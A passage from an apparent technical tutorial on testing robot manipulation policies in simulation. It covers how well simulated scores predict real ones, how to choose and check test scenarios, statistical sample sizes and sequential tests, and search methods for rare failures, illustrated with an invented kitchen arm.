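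The mean Pearson correlation between the policies' simulated and real scores over the seven tasks is 0.911. A high correlation means that the scores fall close to a rising straight line, but simulated scores can still be far from real ones. On the three harder tasks, simulated success averaged about 36 percentage points below real success, yet the correlations are as high as on some of the simpler tasks. One policy stacked the dishes in all 25 real runs but in 34% of simulated runs.

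A second measure covers only rankings. For each policy, it takes the largest real performance gap between that policy and any other that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps over all policies. The average was 0.018, or about two percentage points, so policies that the simulator misranked usually performed about equally in reality. A company could use these results to choose between policies, but the hypothetical reviewer is checking a claim of 90%, so she needs the simulator to get the performance level right as well as the order.

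Automatic reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a simulator will even rank policies correctly. The same researchers rebuilt their tasks with another reconstruction system, PolaRiS, and got a mean correlation more than 0.59 lower. PolaRiS works better after the policies get brief extra training on its simulated data, and the comparison skipped this step, which may explain part of the gap. SimFoundry's figures are for reconstructions of the original scenes, so they don't show that its cousins are equally faithful.

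The WorldComposer experiments included unfamiliar scenes and objects. Lu and colleagues tested four ways of training a policy on setting tableware, opening a microwave and folding cloth. Each task had four levels of novelty, from the training conditions to a new scene with a new object, with 100 simulated and 20 real trials at each level. Averaging over the three tasks gives 16 pairs of simulated and real scores, one for each training method at each level, with a Pearson correlation of 0.91.

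Those averages combine errors in opposite directions. With new scenes and new objects, the best policy, π0, set tableware successfully in 51% of simulated trials and 85% of real ones. It folded cloth successfully in 50% of simulated trials and 35% of real ones. The simulated and real scores also seem to come from differently trained policies. The researchers trained on 100 demonstrations per task for the simulated tests, and on 50 demonstrations by human operators for the real ones. The result suggests that a training method that does well in simulation tends to do well in reality. It is weaker evidence that the simulator can predict how one finished policy, such as the invented arm's, will perform.

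### A checklist of what to vary

All these methods require someone to decide what should differ between scenarios. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 kinds of change, called axes. The paper starts with a task the robot can do and groups changes by whether they affect the image the robot receives, the instruction it receives, the movement it needs to make or some combination of these, which gives seven groups. The kitchen examples here are invented.

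| What changes | Axes | Kitchen examples |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Image augmentations, visual scene, visual task object, viewpoint | Dimmer light, patterned worktop, red mug, tilted camera |
| Instruction | Object properties, rephrasing, references to several objects, human affordances, internet knowledge | "The blue one", "the one in the sink", "something to drink from" |
| Movement | Hidden object properties, hidden scene properties | Mug with a heavy base, greasy worktop |
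| Image and movement | Object poses, interacting scene, morphed objects, robot embodiment, symmetry | Mug on its side, higher worktop, wider mug, new gripper |
| Instruction and movement | Motion adverbs, spatial relations, noun grounding, action verbs | "Slowly", "beside the box", "the fork" instead of "the mug" |
| Image and instruction | New object property | A green mug, which the instruction now calls green |
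| All three | New object | A ladle |

The reviewer can mark each axis on the list as inside or outside the company's claim. The claim covers one model of arm, so she can leave out new grippers. Greasy worktops belong in the test if buyers have them, and they are easy to forget because they may look the same as clean ones. If the simulator's friction values are guesses, she could run the same scene with several plausible values.

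Gao and colleagues tried the list on a real robot. They used four tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and 55 variations of them, which covered 13 of the 22 axes. They tested three policies five times in each condition, for a total of 885 trials. The policies struggled on most axes. They had particular trouble when the instructions changed, even though all three included language models.

They also measured how well performance on one axis predicts performance on others in the same group. Across the models they tested, the average correlation was 0.84 among image axes and −0.07 among instruction axes. A tester who is short of time can therefore drop some image tests more safely than instruction tests. A policy that handles both "pick up the mug" and "grab the mug" may still fail on "pick up the thing in the sink". These figures come from only a few models. Camera viewpoint is worth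 testing separately because it was much harder for the policies than the other image axes.

The taxonomy is limited as a checklist because it covers only short tasks and single changes to them. Gao and colleagues derived the axes from challenges in earlier research and expect that more will need to be added.

### Measuring coverage

After choosing the factors, the reviewer needs to know how much of the space her scenarios cover. Suppose she picks four factors with three values each: the object (mug, fork or sponge), the light (bright, dim or low sun), the worktop (wood, steel or tile) and the clutter (none, some or heavy).

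*Factor coverage* is the share of individual factor values that appear in at least one scenario. With four factors and three values each, three scenarios can cover all twelve values. But if the fork appears only in bright light, the test won't reveal a problem specific to forks in dim light. Testing every combination would take $3^4 = 81$ scenarios.

*Pairwise coverage* is a compromise. It requires every value of each factor to appear at least once with every value of every other factor. Four factors form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, so there are 54 to cover. One scenario covers six of them, one for each pair of factors. At least nine scenarios are therefore necessary, and these nine are enough:

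| | Object | Light | Worktop | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mug | bright | wood | none |
| 2 | mug | dim | steel | some |
| 3 | mug | low sun | tile | heavy |
| 4 | fork | bright | steel | heavy |
| 5 | fork | dim | tile | none |
| 6 | fork | low sun | wood | some |
| 7 | sponge | bright | tile | some |
| 8 | sponge | dim | wood | heavy |
| 9 | sponge | low sun | steel | none |

If two conditions together always make the arm fail, it will fail in at least one of these nine scenarios. But the overall score does not estimate the arm's average performance, because each object appears in a third of the scenarios regardless of how common it is among the objects buyers own. An arm that fails with every fork and succeeds with everything else would score 67%. If forks make up 15% of buyers' objects, its true success rate is 85%.

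The reviewer could correct that mistake by weighting the results for each object, but she can't weight combinations she never ran. An arm that fails only with forks on steel worktops in dim light would pass all nine scenarios. How much this matters to buyers depends on how often those three conditions occur together, which she can't learn from the nine results.

*Frequency-weighted coverage* takes these proportions into account. If $S$ is the set of different combinations tested and $p(s)$ the share of buyers' situations in which combination $s$ occurs, then

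$$C = \sum_{s \in S} p(s).$$

Suppose the first value of each factor occurs in 70% of situations and the other two in 15% each, and the factors are independent. A mug in bright light on uncluttered wood accounts for $0.7^4$, or 24%, of situations, and all nine pairwise scenarios together account for only 26%. The reviewer could instead test that most common combination and the eight that differ from it in one factor. These nine scenarios account for 65% of situations, but they include only 30 of the 54 pairs of values, and none combines two unusual conditions.

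A plain average of the scores can still be wrong when weighted coverage is high, because common combinations need more weight than rare ones and the scores on untested combinations are unknown. To estimate the average, the reviewer should draw scenarios at random from the buyers' distribution, or at least with known probabilities so she can reweight the results. She can also run the pairwise set to look for weaknesses, as long as she reports the two scores separately.

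All three measures also depend on how someone divided the factors into categories. If "dim" is a single category, a set can cover it completely with one lamp setting. Menzel and colleagues discuss a proposal to choose test values by grouping similar ones, checking the boundaries of each range and then combining the chosen values. They note that this makes test generation systematic but doesn't provide a way to determine meaningful coverage.

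### Checking each scenario

Generators make mistakes, so the reviewer needs to check the scenarios before she trusts any score. She can start by checking that the task is possible in each one. If the generator has fused a mug into the worktop, for example, every arm will fail. If 5% of scenarios are impossible, a perfect arm scores 95%, and an arm needs to succeed in almost 95% of the remaining scenarios to reach 90% overall.

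One successful run by any controller of the same arm shows that a scenario is solvable, whether the controller is a person operating the simulated arm or a script with access to the exact position of every object. SimFoundry and WorldComposer used these two kinds of controller to collect training demonstrations, and the same runs could also serve as a check. A failed run is much weaker evidence that a scenario is unsolvable, since the script may be bad at the task. If the reviewer deleted every scenario that her script failed, she would make the test easier. She also has to keep scenarios that the arm can't solve if they fall within the claim being tested. For example, if the claim covers saucepans and some are too heavy for the arm, those failures count.

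The next check is whether the situation could occur. Rules can easily catch some contradictions, such as a car overtaking another while driving more slowly. Judging whether an object is realistic is harder. SimFoundry instructs its vision-language model to accept a green banana, reject a red one, and be strict about unusual objects. This filter keeps out nonsense, but it would also leave the test set with too few of the unusual objects found in real kitchens, such as novelty mugs and broken handles. The reviewer should look through a sample of the rejected scenarios as well as the accepted ones.

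Finally, she has to check the scoring. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) uses a standard definition of a test case as a scenario together with its pass or fail criteria. The criteria can be wrong even when the scenario is fine. One of SimFoundry's generated tasks is to put an orange cup in a bowl, but its goal condition is that the cup is *on top of* the bowl. For a similar instruction with a baseball, the condition is *inside*. In WorldComposer, the robot should pour water without spilling, but a trial counts as a success if more than 60% of the simulated water enters a box-shaped region around the cup, so a robot that spilled a third of the water would pass.

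Errors of this kind can change the verdict on the invented arm. Suppose the arm succeeds in 85% of scenarios, and the scorer passes every success but also one failure in three, perhaps because it can't detect chipped cups. The measured score is then $0.85 + 0.15/3 = 0.90$. To find such errors, the reviewer should watch a random sample of both passed and failed episodes and judge them herself, without seeing the automatic result.

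### Recording the set

Another tester should be able to rebuild the same set of scenarios. According to Menzel and colleagues, ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, requires each test specification to include a unique identifier, a reference to what the test verifies, the preconditions and configuration, the environmental conditions, the inputs over time, and the expected behaviour with its acceptable variations. For the invented arm, these details would include the policy version, the starting pose, the lighting, the written instruction and the 60-second limit. The record should also link each concrete scenario to the template and use case it came from. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) identifies this link as an advantage of the three-level scheme.

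For a procedural generator, the tester has to record the random seeds, the code, the asset library and the exact simulator version, since a seed may produce a different kitchen after an update. For a reconstructed scene, the tester has to save the finished shapes, settled positions, masses, friction values and any manual adjustments as well as the video and prompts, because the same inputs may not produce the same scene again. SimFoundry, for example, uses vision-language models through a remote provider, and its developers warn that identical inputs can give different outputs.

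The record should also give each scenario's probability of entering the set, because nobody can reweight the results without it. It should list the rejected scenarios with the reasons, and include the scorer's code and the results of the manual check. It should also show which assets and source rooms the company used in training. If the set has to stay closed, a third party can hold the record.

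## How many held-out scenarios are enough

How many kitchens the reviewer needs depends on what she wants to conclude. If the invented arm never fails, 29 kitchens are enough to support the 90% claim. To tell an arm that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 85% of the time, she needs about 900 kitchens for each arm.

Testing on more kitchens reduces only the sampling error. The usual formulas are valid only if she draws each kitchen independently and at random from the distribution the claim is about, so they don't apply to the pairwise set she built to look for weaknesses.

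### Tests with no failures

Suppose a policy fails in a share $q$ of scenarios. The chance that it succeeds in all of $n$ independent scenarios is $(1-q)^n$. For $q = 5\%$ and $n = 59$ this chance is 4.8%, so a tester who sees 59 successes in a row can rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. In general, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ scenarios without a failure is

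$$1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is close to $3/n$ for large $n$. Allowing for a single failure raises the number of scenarios by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Scenarios, no failures | Scenarios, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The tester has to choose a column, and so how many failures to allow, before she starts. Suppose she plans 59 scenarios, sees one failure, and continues to 93, hoping to see no more. A policy that fails 5% of the time can now pass with either no failures in 59 scenarios or one in 93, which raises its chance of passing from just under 5% to about 7.5%.

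A perfect record over a few trials still leaves a wide range of possible success rates. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials give a lower bound of only 83.2% on the success rate, using a two-sided 95% interval. Good policies also often fail tests that require a perfect record. If the invented arm's true success rate is 94%, it has about a one-in-six chance of getting through 29 kitchens without a failure.

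A tester would need about three million scenarios to rule out a failure rate of one in a million this way. She may need fewer if she uses importance sampling, which means sampling dangerous scenarios more often and reweighting the results.

### Estimating a success rate

Most policies fail sometimes, so the tester has to estimate how often. If the true success rate is near $p$, a 95% interval that extends $h$ on either side of the measured rate takes about

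$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

scenarios. Near 80%, that is 246 for ±5 percentage points and 1,537 for ±2. Halving the width takes four times as many. Rates near 50% need the most. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark that runs each policy ten times per task, warns that ten episodes leave an uncertainty of about ±30 points on a single task when the rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 episodes for any claim about one task, which brings the uncertainty down to about ±10.

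This formula breaks down in short tests and for rates close to 0% or 100%. After 20 successes in 20 episodes, it gives an interval of zero width. The *exact binomial* interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, works directly from the probabilities of each possible count. For $k$ successes in $n$ scenarios, the one-sided 95% lower bound is the rate $p_L$ at which $k$ or more successes would have a 5% chance:

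$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p_L^{\,i}\,(1-p_L)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

When $k = n$, this reduces to the formula for a test with no failures.

Suppose the invented arm succeeds in 282 of 300 different kitchens, with one attempt each. The measured rate is 94% and the lower bound is about 91%, so the result supports the 90% claim for the distribution the reviewer sampled. Four more failures would have pushed the bound below 90%.

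The exact bound is slightly too cautious because a count of successes can only be a whole number. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses a tighter version that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count. This version holds with exactly the stated confidence, and its average shortfall below the true success rate is the smallest of any valid lower bound. The drawback is that two testers with identical results can get slightly different bounds.

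They applied it to a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. When none of the other objects on the table were red, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, which gave a 95% lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the bound was 3.5%. To plan a test, a tester can specify any two of the confidence level, the number of trials, and the largest average gap between the bound and the true success rate, and their software calculates the third. With 50 trials at 95% confidence, the largest average gap is 11.8 points.

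To confirm a claim, a tester usually needs the policy to be better than claimed, and the size of this margin largely determines how many scenarios she needs. Let $p_0$ be the claimed rate and $p_1$ the true one. For an 80% chance of confirming the claim with a one-sided 95% bound, she needs about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2.$$

The chance that a test detects something that is really there is the test's *power*, which is 80% here. For the invented company's claim of 90%:

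| Arm's true success rate | Kitchens needed |
|---|---|
| 96% | about 120 |
| 94% | about 300 |
| 92% | about 1,300 |
| 91% | about 5,400 |

If the arm's true success rate is exactly 90%, the claim is true, but the test will confirm it at most one time in twenty, no matter how many kitchens the reviewer tests.

### Intervals for partial scores

Some tests give partial credit, such as 0.5 for lifting the mug but missing the box. Binomial intervals don't apply to these scores. Hoeffding's inequality does, because it holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1. It guarantees an interval of $\pm h$ with 95% confidence when

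$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2h^2}.$$

For ±5 points, that is 738 scenarios, three times the 246 above. The number is high partly because the inequality allows for the widest possible spread of scores, even if the actual scores are close together.

A *betting-based* interval takes advantage of a narrow spread. Badithela and colleagues use one developed by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. To check whether the average score could be some value $m$, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each episode in turn. When episode $i$ ends with score $Y_i$, the gambler's money changes by a factor of

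$$1 + \lambda_i (Y_i - m).$$

The gambler sets the stake $\lambda_i$ using only earlier scores, and keeps it small enough that the money can never become negative. If the true average is $m$, the game is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. So if it reaches 20, the tester can reject $m$. To find both ends of the interval, she uses two gamblers, one betting that the average is above $m$ and the other that it is below, and tracks the average of their money. The interval contains every $m$ she hasn't rejected.

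If the scores vary little, the gamblers can bet heavily and rule out a wrong $m$ after fewer scenarios. The normal approximation gives a rough estimate of how many fewer are needed. Pass-or-fail results with an 80% success rate have a standard deviation of 0.4, and an interval of ±5 points takes about 246 scenarios. If partial scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the same interval takes about 62. A betting-based interval needs somewhat more than 62, but it does get narrower when the scores vary less, unlike an interval from Hoeffding's inequality.

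Averages can also hide a few very bad episodes, so Vincent and colleagues bound the whole distribution of scores. Under a standard version of this bound, with 95% confidence, the true share of episodes below any given score exceeds the observed share by no more than $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$. For 50 episodes, that is about 17 percentage points. If 2 of 50 episodes scored below 0.2, the true share could be as high as 21%. Vincent and colleagues recommend a slightly tighter version.

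### Repeated attempts in the same scenario

Building kitchens takes work, so the reviewer might prefer to run ten attempts in each of 30 kitchens. That also makes 300 episodes, but they provide less information about kitchens in general. If the arm can't see a fork on one kitchen's dark worktop, it will probably miss the fork in all ten attempts there.

Let $p_i$ be the arm's success rate in kitchen $i$ and $p$ its average over all kitchens. The variance of a single attempt in a random kitchen has two parts:

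$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between kitchens}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}_{\text{within kitchens}}.$$

Extra attempts in the same kitchen average out only the variation within it. If $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between kitchens, then $k$ attempts in each of $m$ kitchens give a measured rate with variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{mk}\,\big[1 + (k-1)\rho\big].$$

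Statisticians call the factor in brackets the *design effect*. Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent episodes that would give an equally precise estimate.

Suppose the invented arm again succeeds in 282 of 300 episodes, but with ten attempts in each of 30 kitchens and $\rho = 0.5$. This could happen if the arm always succeeded in eight of every nine kitchens and about half the time in the ninth. The design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, so the 300 episodes give about as much information as 55 independent ones. The measured rate is still 94%, but the lower bound falls to about 86%, which no longer supports the claim. Running a hundred attempts in each kitchen would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed $m/\rho$, or 60.

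The same 300 episodes can be worth very different amounts.

| Design | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kitchens, 1 attempt each | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 100 kitchens, 3 attempts each | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| 60 kitchens, 5 attempts each | 214 | 100 | 60 |
| 30 kitchens, 10 attempts each | 158 | 55 | 30 |
| 10 kitchens, 30 attempts each | 77 | 19 | 10 |

The last column applies when neither the policy nor the simulator is random, so every repeat gives the same result. If either is random, repeats are still useful for finding out whether the arm always fails in a particular kitchen or only occasionally.

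The reviewer usually won't know $\rho$ in advance. She can estimate it from a pilot with a few repeats, or calculate one average per kitchen and treat the 30 averages as her data. She can also resample whole groups of episodes. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine robot policies on LIBERO's simulated tasks while changing the hardware, for example by moving a camera or wearing down the gripper pads. Each condition had 500 episodes, with 50 starting positions for each of ten tasks. To calculate an interval, they drew ten tasks at random with replacement, kept all 50 episodes of each task together, recomputed the result, and repeated this 5,000 times.

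The policy π0.5 ranked first on all four groups of tasks at the middle level of disturbance. But on the group with the longest tasks, it stayed first in only 65% of the resamples, so a different ten tasks could easily have put another policy first. Cui and colleagues caution that ten tasks are few for resampling and that they did not check whether the intervals reach their stated confidence.

Whether to treat scenes or tasks as the independent samples depends on the claim. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports running each policy three times on each of 2,000 LIBERO starting scenes. The analysis averages the three runs for each scene and resamples scenes, so it doesn't treat 6,000 runs as 6,000 scenes. For one difference of 0.47 points between two policies, this gives an interval from 0.12 to 0.82 points. That interval suits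 a claim about new starting scenes in the same tasks. Resampling whole tasks widened it to between 0.07 and 0.98 points.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, recommends counting objects instead of runs when making claims about unseen objects. For a claim about knives in general, the 5,400 runs with five unseen knives described earlier provide no more information than $5/\rho$ independent runs.

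Episodes can also affect each other directly. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks, a simulated robot does one job after another without a reset, so a part it drops early may still be in the way later. The paper recommends treating the whole run as one observation, or modelling the dependence between jobs.

### Comparing two policies

A comparison has sampling error on both sides, so it takes more scenarios than an estimate of one rate. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with a two-sided 5% test, each policy needs about

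$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

scenarios. Telling 80% from 85% takes about 900 for each policy. *Physical AI* gives about 356 for telling 60% from 70%.

These figures assume that each policy gets its own random scenarios. If both run in the same ones, difficult kitchens lower both scores and much of the variation cancels. Scenarios where both policies succeed or both fail then reveal nothing about which is better. Let $b$ be the share of scenarios in which only the new policy succeeds and $c$ the share in which only the old one does. The number of shared scenarios needed is about

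$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[b + c - (b-c)^2\big]}{(b-c)^2}.$$

Suppose two versions of the invented arm succeed in 80% and 85% of kitchens. If their failures are unrelated, $b$ is 17% and $c$ is 12%, and the formula again gives about 900 kitchens. If the versions tend to fail in the same kitchens, fewer are needed. About 460 are enough when $b$ is 10% and $c$ is 5%, and about 275 when they are 7% and 2%. This reduction takes almost no extra effort in a simulator, which can present exactly the same kitchen to both versions.

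The corresponding exact test, McNemar's test, treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* gives an example where a new method succeeded in 19 episodes that the old one failed, and failed in 8 where the old one succeeded. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 5.2% of such tests, just above the usual 5% threshold.

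The consistency of a difference across policies can matter more than its average size. When Cui and colleagues compared types of hardware fault, two types whose average success rates differed by 19 points were not statistically distinguishable, because different policies did worse under different faults. Two other types differed by only 2.3 points, but so consistently that the test distinguished them.

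Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. Suppose the invented company says a cheaper camera makes the arm no worse. The reviewer should agree in advance on the largest acceptable loss, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within it. Cui and colleagues did this for the mildest level of each hardware fault, allowing a loss of 5% of the normal success rate. The measured loss was 1.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 2.2%, so the mildest level passed, but the next level failed the same check.

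### Stopping a test early

Testers naturally look at results as they arrive and want to stop when the answer seems clear. With an ordinary significance test, this produces false findings. If two policies are equally good and a tester applies a 5% test ten times at equal intervals, stopping at the first significant result, she has about a 19% chance of declaring a difference. Adding trials after a disappointing result causes the same problem.

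A *sequential test* lets the tester check the results repeatedly as trials come in. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP, which compares two policies on success or failure. The tester chooses a maximum number of trials and an overall false-alarm rate, such as 5%. STEP treats that rate as a budget and spreads it evenly over the planned trials. For each stage of the experiment, a program works out which pairs of success counts are lopsided enough to stop, choosing as many as it can without exceeding the budget available by that stage. It calculates the false-alarm risk by assuming that the policies are equally good, at many different success rates. The program runs before the first trial, so the tester only has to look up each new pair of counts.

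In one experiment, two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP and two older sequential tests would all have detected the difference after 17 to 23 trials per version. Each set of 50 trials used five starting positions ten times each, so the results are good evidence about those five positions but weaker evidence about others.

Detecting a small difference still takes many trials. A policy for putting a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68 of 100 trials when other objects were on the counter 20% of the time, and in 59 of 100 when they were there 40% of the time. None of the statistical tests reached a decision about this difference. Snyder and colleagues calculated that a tester would need to plan for about 500 trials if the true rates were 68% and 59%.

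Partial scores can shorten a comparison further. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced a test called N-SCORE that uses the betting idea directly. It starts with an evidence score of 1. After each trial, it multiplies the score by

$$1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the scores of the new and old policies and $\xi$, between 0 and 1, is a stake set from earlier trials. If the new policy is no better on average, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can stop when it does. For example, with a stake of 0.5 and scores of 0.8 and 0.4, each trial raises the evidence by 20%, and the 17th trial takes it past 20.

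They applied both tests to existing results from five simulated tasks with 2,000 episodes in total. STEP, using only success or failure, would have needed 1,280 of those episodes, while N-SCORE, using partial credit for completed steps, would have needed 598. On five real tasks with 500 trials, STEP would have needed 376 trials and N-SCORE 286. But on artificial data with only successes and failures, STEP needed fewer trials, 95 on average compared with about 120 for N-SCORE.

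A policy can earn a higher average partial score without succeeding more often. One version of the invented arm might nearly always lift the mug and then miss the box, while another either finishes the job or never starts. The company's claim is about finishing the job, so the reviewer should use partial scores only to learn about progress or to choose between versions.

Sequential tests still require independent trials from a stable distribution. Vincent and colleagues give the example of changing light at sunset, which breaks this assumption. Stopping early also means testing fewer scenarios, so a tester who wants to know about subgroups may prefer to continue.

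### Subgroups and multiple comparisons

The company's claim is about the average over 40 object categories. A buyer might want at least 90% success in every category, which is a much stronger claim. In the reviewer's 300 kitchens, a category that accounts for 5% of objects comes up about 15 times. Even if the arm succeeds every time, the lower bound for that category is only 82%.

Suppose the arm's true rate is 96% in all 40 categories. With 120 kitchens per category, it has an 80% chance of passing each test, but almost no chance of passing all 40. To raise that chance to about 80%, the reviewer would need roughly 280 kitchens per category, or 11,000 altogether. She would have to include rare categories more often than buyers encounter them, then weight the results in the overall average to correct for this.

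The opposite problem arises when a tester looks through many subgroups for anything interesting. If she runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would use the 0.25% level. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and finds at least as many real differences. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next smallest with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Cui and colleagues used it on all 55 pairs of hardware faults and found that 35 differed.

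A tester needs to correct for multiple tests if any one of them could produce a finding, but not if the claim requires every test to pass. If the arm's true success rate on forks is below 90%, the forks test has at most a 5% chance of passing it, however many other categories there are. Snyder and colleagues used STEP at the 1% level to show that one policy was better than another on each of three simulated tasks, and added the levels to get an overall error rate of 3%. That was stricter than necessary, since the chance of wrongly declaring the policy better on all three was at most 1%.

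The reviewer should also write down the subgroups she cares about before she sees any results. If she notices afterwards that the arm failed with four of six blue mugs, she can test the arm on new blue mugs, but she shouldn't count the original six as confirmation, because she got the idea from them.

### Differences between training runs

Training is partly random, for example in the order of the examples, so repeating the same procedure produces policies with different success rates. This variation matters if the invented company claims that a new training method is better or expects the next version to be as good, but it doesn't affect the company's claim about the one policy it ships.

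For a claim about a training method, each independently trained policy is one observation. *Same Label, Different Interface* (2026), which compares ways of turning a policy's outputs into robot movements, uses ten trained policies per condition. It tests each policy in 128 environments but doesn't count these as separate training runs. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) reports the spread between three training runs separately from the uncertainty due to the limited number of episodes.

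Suppose the success rates of the invented company's training runs have a standard deviation of 3 points. Even if the reviewer measured every trained policy perfectly, three runs would give an interval of about ±7.5 points for the method's average, and ten runs would give about ±2. Testing each policy in more kitchens would not narrow either interval.

### How many episodes robot studies use

Most tests on physical robots are far smaller than these calculations recommend. Snyder and colleagues put the usual range at 10 to 60 trials per setting, and Vincent and colleagues note that fewer than 50 is common. For example, *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) reports 18 or 20 trials per method on each task, with three or four for each arrangement of the objects. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) uses 30 for each combination of task and policy. When the success rate is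 near 50%, the uncertainty is about ±22 percentage points with 20 independent trials and about ±18 with 30.

The Toyota Research Institute used a stricter procedure in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which compared policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one. The team ran 50 real trials and, in nearly all cases, 200 simulated trials for each policy, task and condition. Every policy faced the same starting positions. On the real robots, the operator recreated each position by matching the camera view to a stored image, then ran the policies in random order without knowing which was which. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the real trials and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of them.

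With the larger samples, the team could detect medium-sized differences but not small ones. Near a 50% success rate, an ordinary comparison with 50 trials per policy has 80% power only for gaps of about 27 points or more. With 200 trials per policy, that falls to about 14 points. The team corrected for the number of policies in each comparison but not for the number of tasks, so some differences on individual tasks could be false findings. They also say their intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

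Simulation makes much larger samples practical. Cui and colleagues ran 881,500 episodes in total, but each task group contained only ten tasks, and their intervals for each group depend on those ten.

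## Finding rare failures and estimating their rate

Suppose the invented company also says that its arm breaks a glass in only 1 of every 100,000 episodes. The reviewer could check this by drawing kitchens at random and counting broken glasses. If the true rate is $q$, the standard error of her estimate, as a share of $q$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{nq}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nq}}.$$

Since $nq$ is the expected number of failures, a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 broken glasses, or about 10 million kitchens. At up to 60 seconds per episode, that is up to 19 years of simulated time. A thousand simulators running in real time would need up to a week, and the reviewer would have to repeat the test for every new version of the arm.

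Cars need far more testing, because fatal crashes are so rare. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is an independent trial with that chance of a death, the zero-failure bound used earlier for kitchens gives, at 95% confidence,

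$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years and involve about 96 deaths.

Some fleets are now much larger. Waymo's driverless taxis drove about 39 million miles across Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, according to figures collected by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. But a company drives those miles after it has put the cars on the road, and it may change the software along the way.

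Simulated miles cost less, but nearly all of them are uneventful. A tester can save time by searching for failures directly, or by sampling dangerous situations more often and then correcting the estimated failure rate for the oversampling.

### Searching for failures

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Search methods address the first two.

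The simplest approach treats the search as an optimisation problem. The reviewer needs a number that measures how close each episode came to failure, such as the smallest distance between the arm and the glass. She also chooses what can vary, such as the position of the glass and the angle of the lamp. An evolutionary algorithm might run 100 random kitchens, keep the 20 in which the arm passed closest to the glass, and combine and slightly alter their settings to make 100 new kitchens. It repeats this until the arm hits the glass. *Bayesian optimisation* may need fewer episodes, which helps if the simulator is slow. It fits a statistical model to the distances measured so far, then runs a kitchen where the model predicts a small distance or is very uncertain.

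These methods need only one number per episode from the simulator. But they can get stuck, for example on kitchens where the arm always passes a centimetre from the glass without touching it. They also struggle when events can occur throughout an episode. If a simulated person can do any of ten things each second for 60 seconds, there are $10^{60}$ possible sequences.

*Adaptive stress testing* builds such a sequence one step at a time and looks for the most likely failure. At each step before a failure, the search algorithm receives a reward of

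$$\log p(x_t \mid s_t),$$

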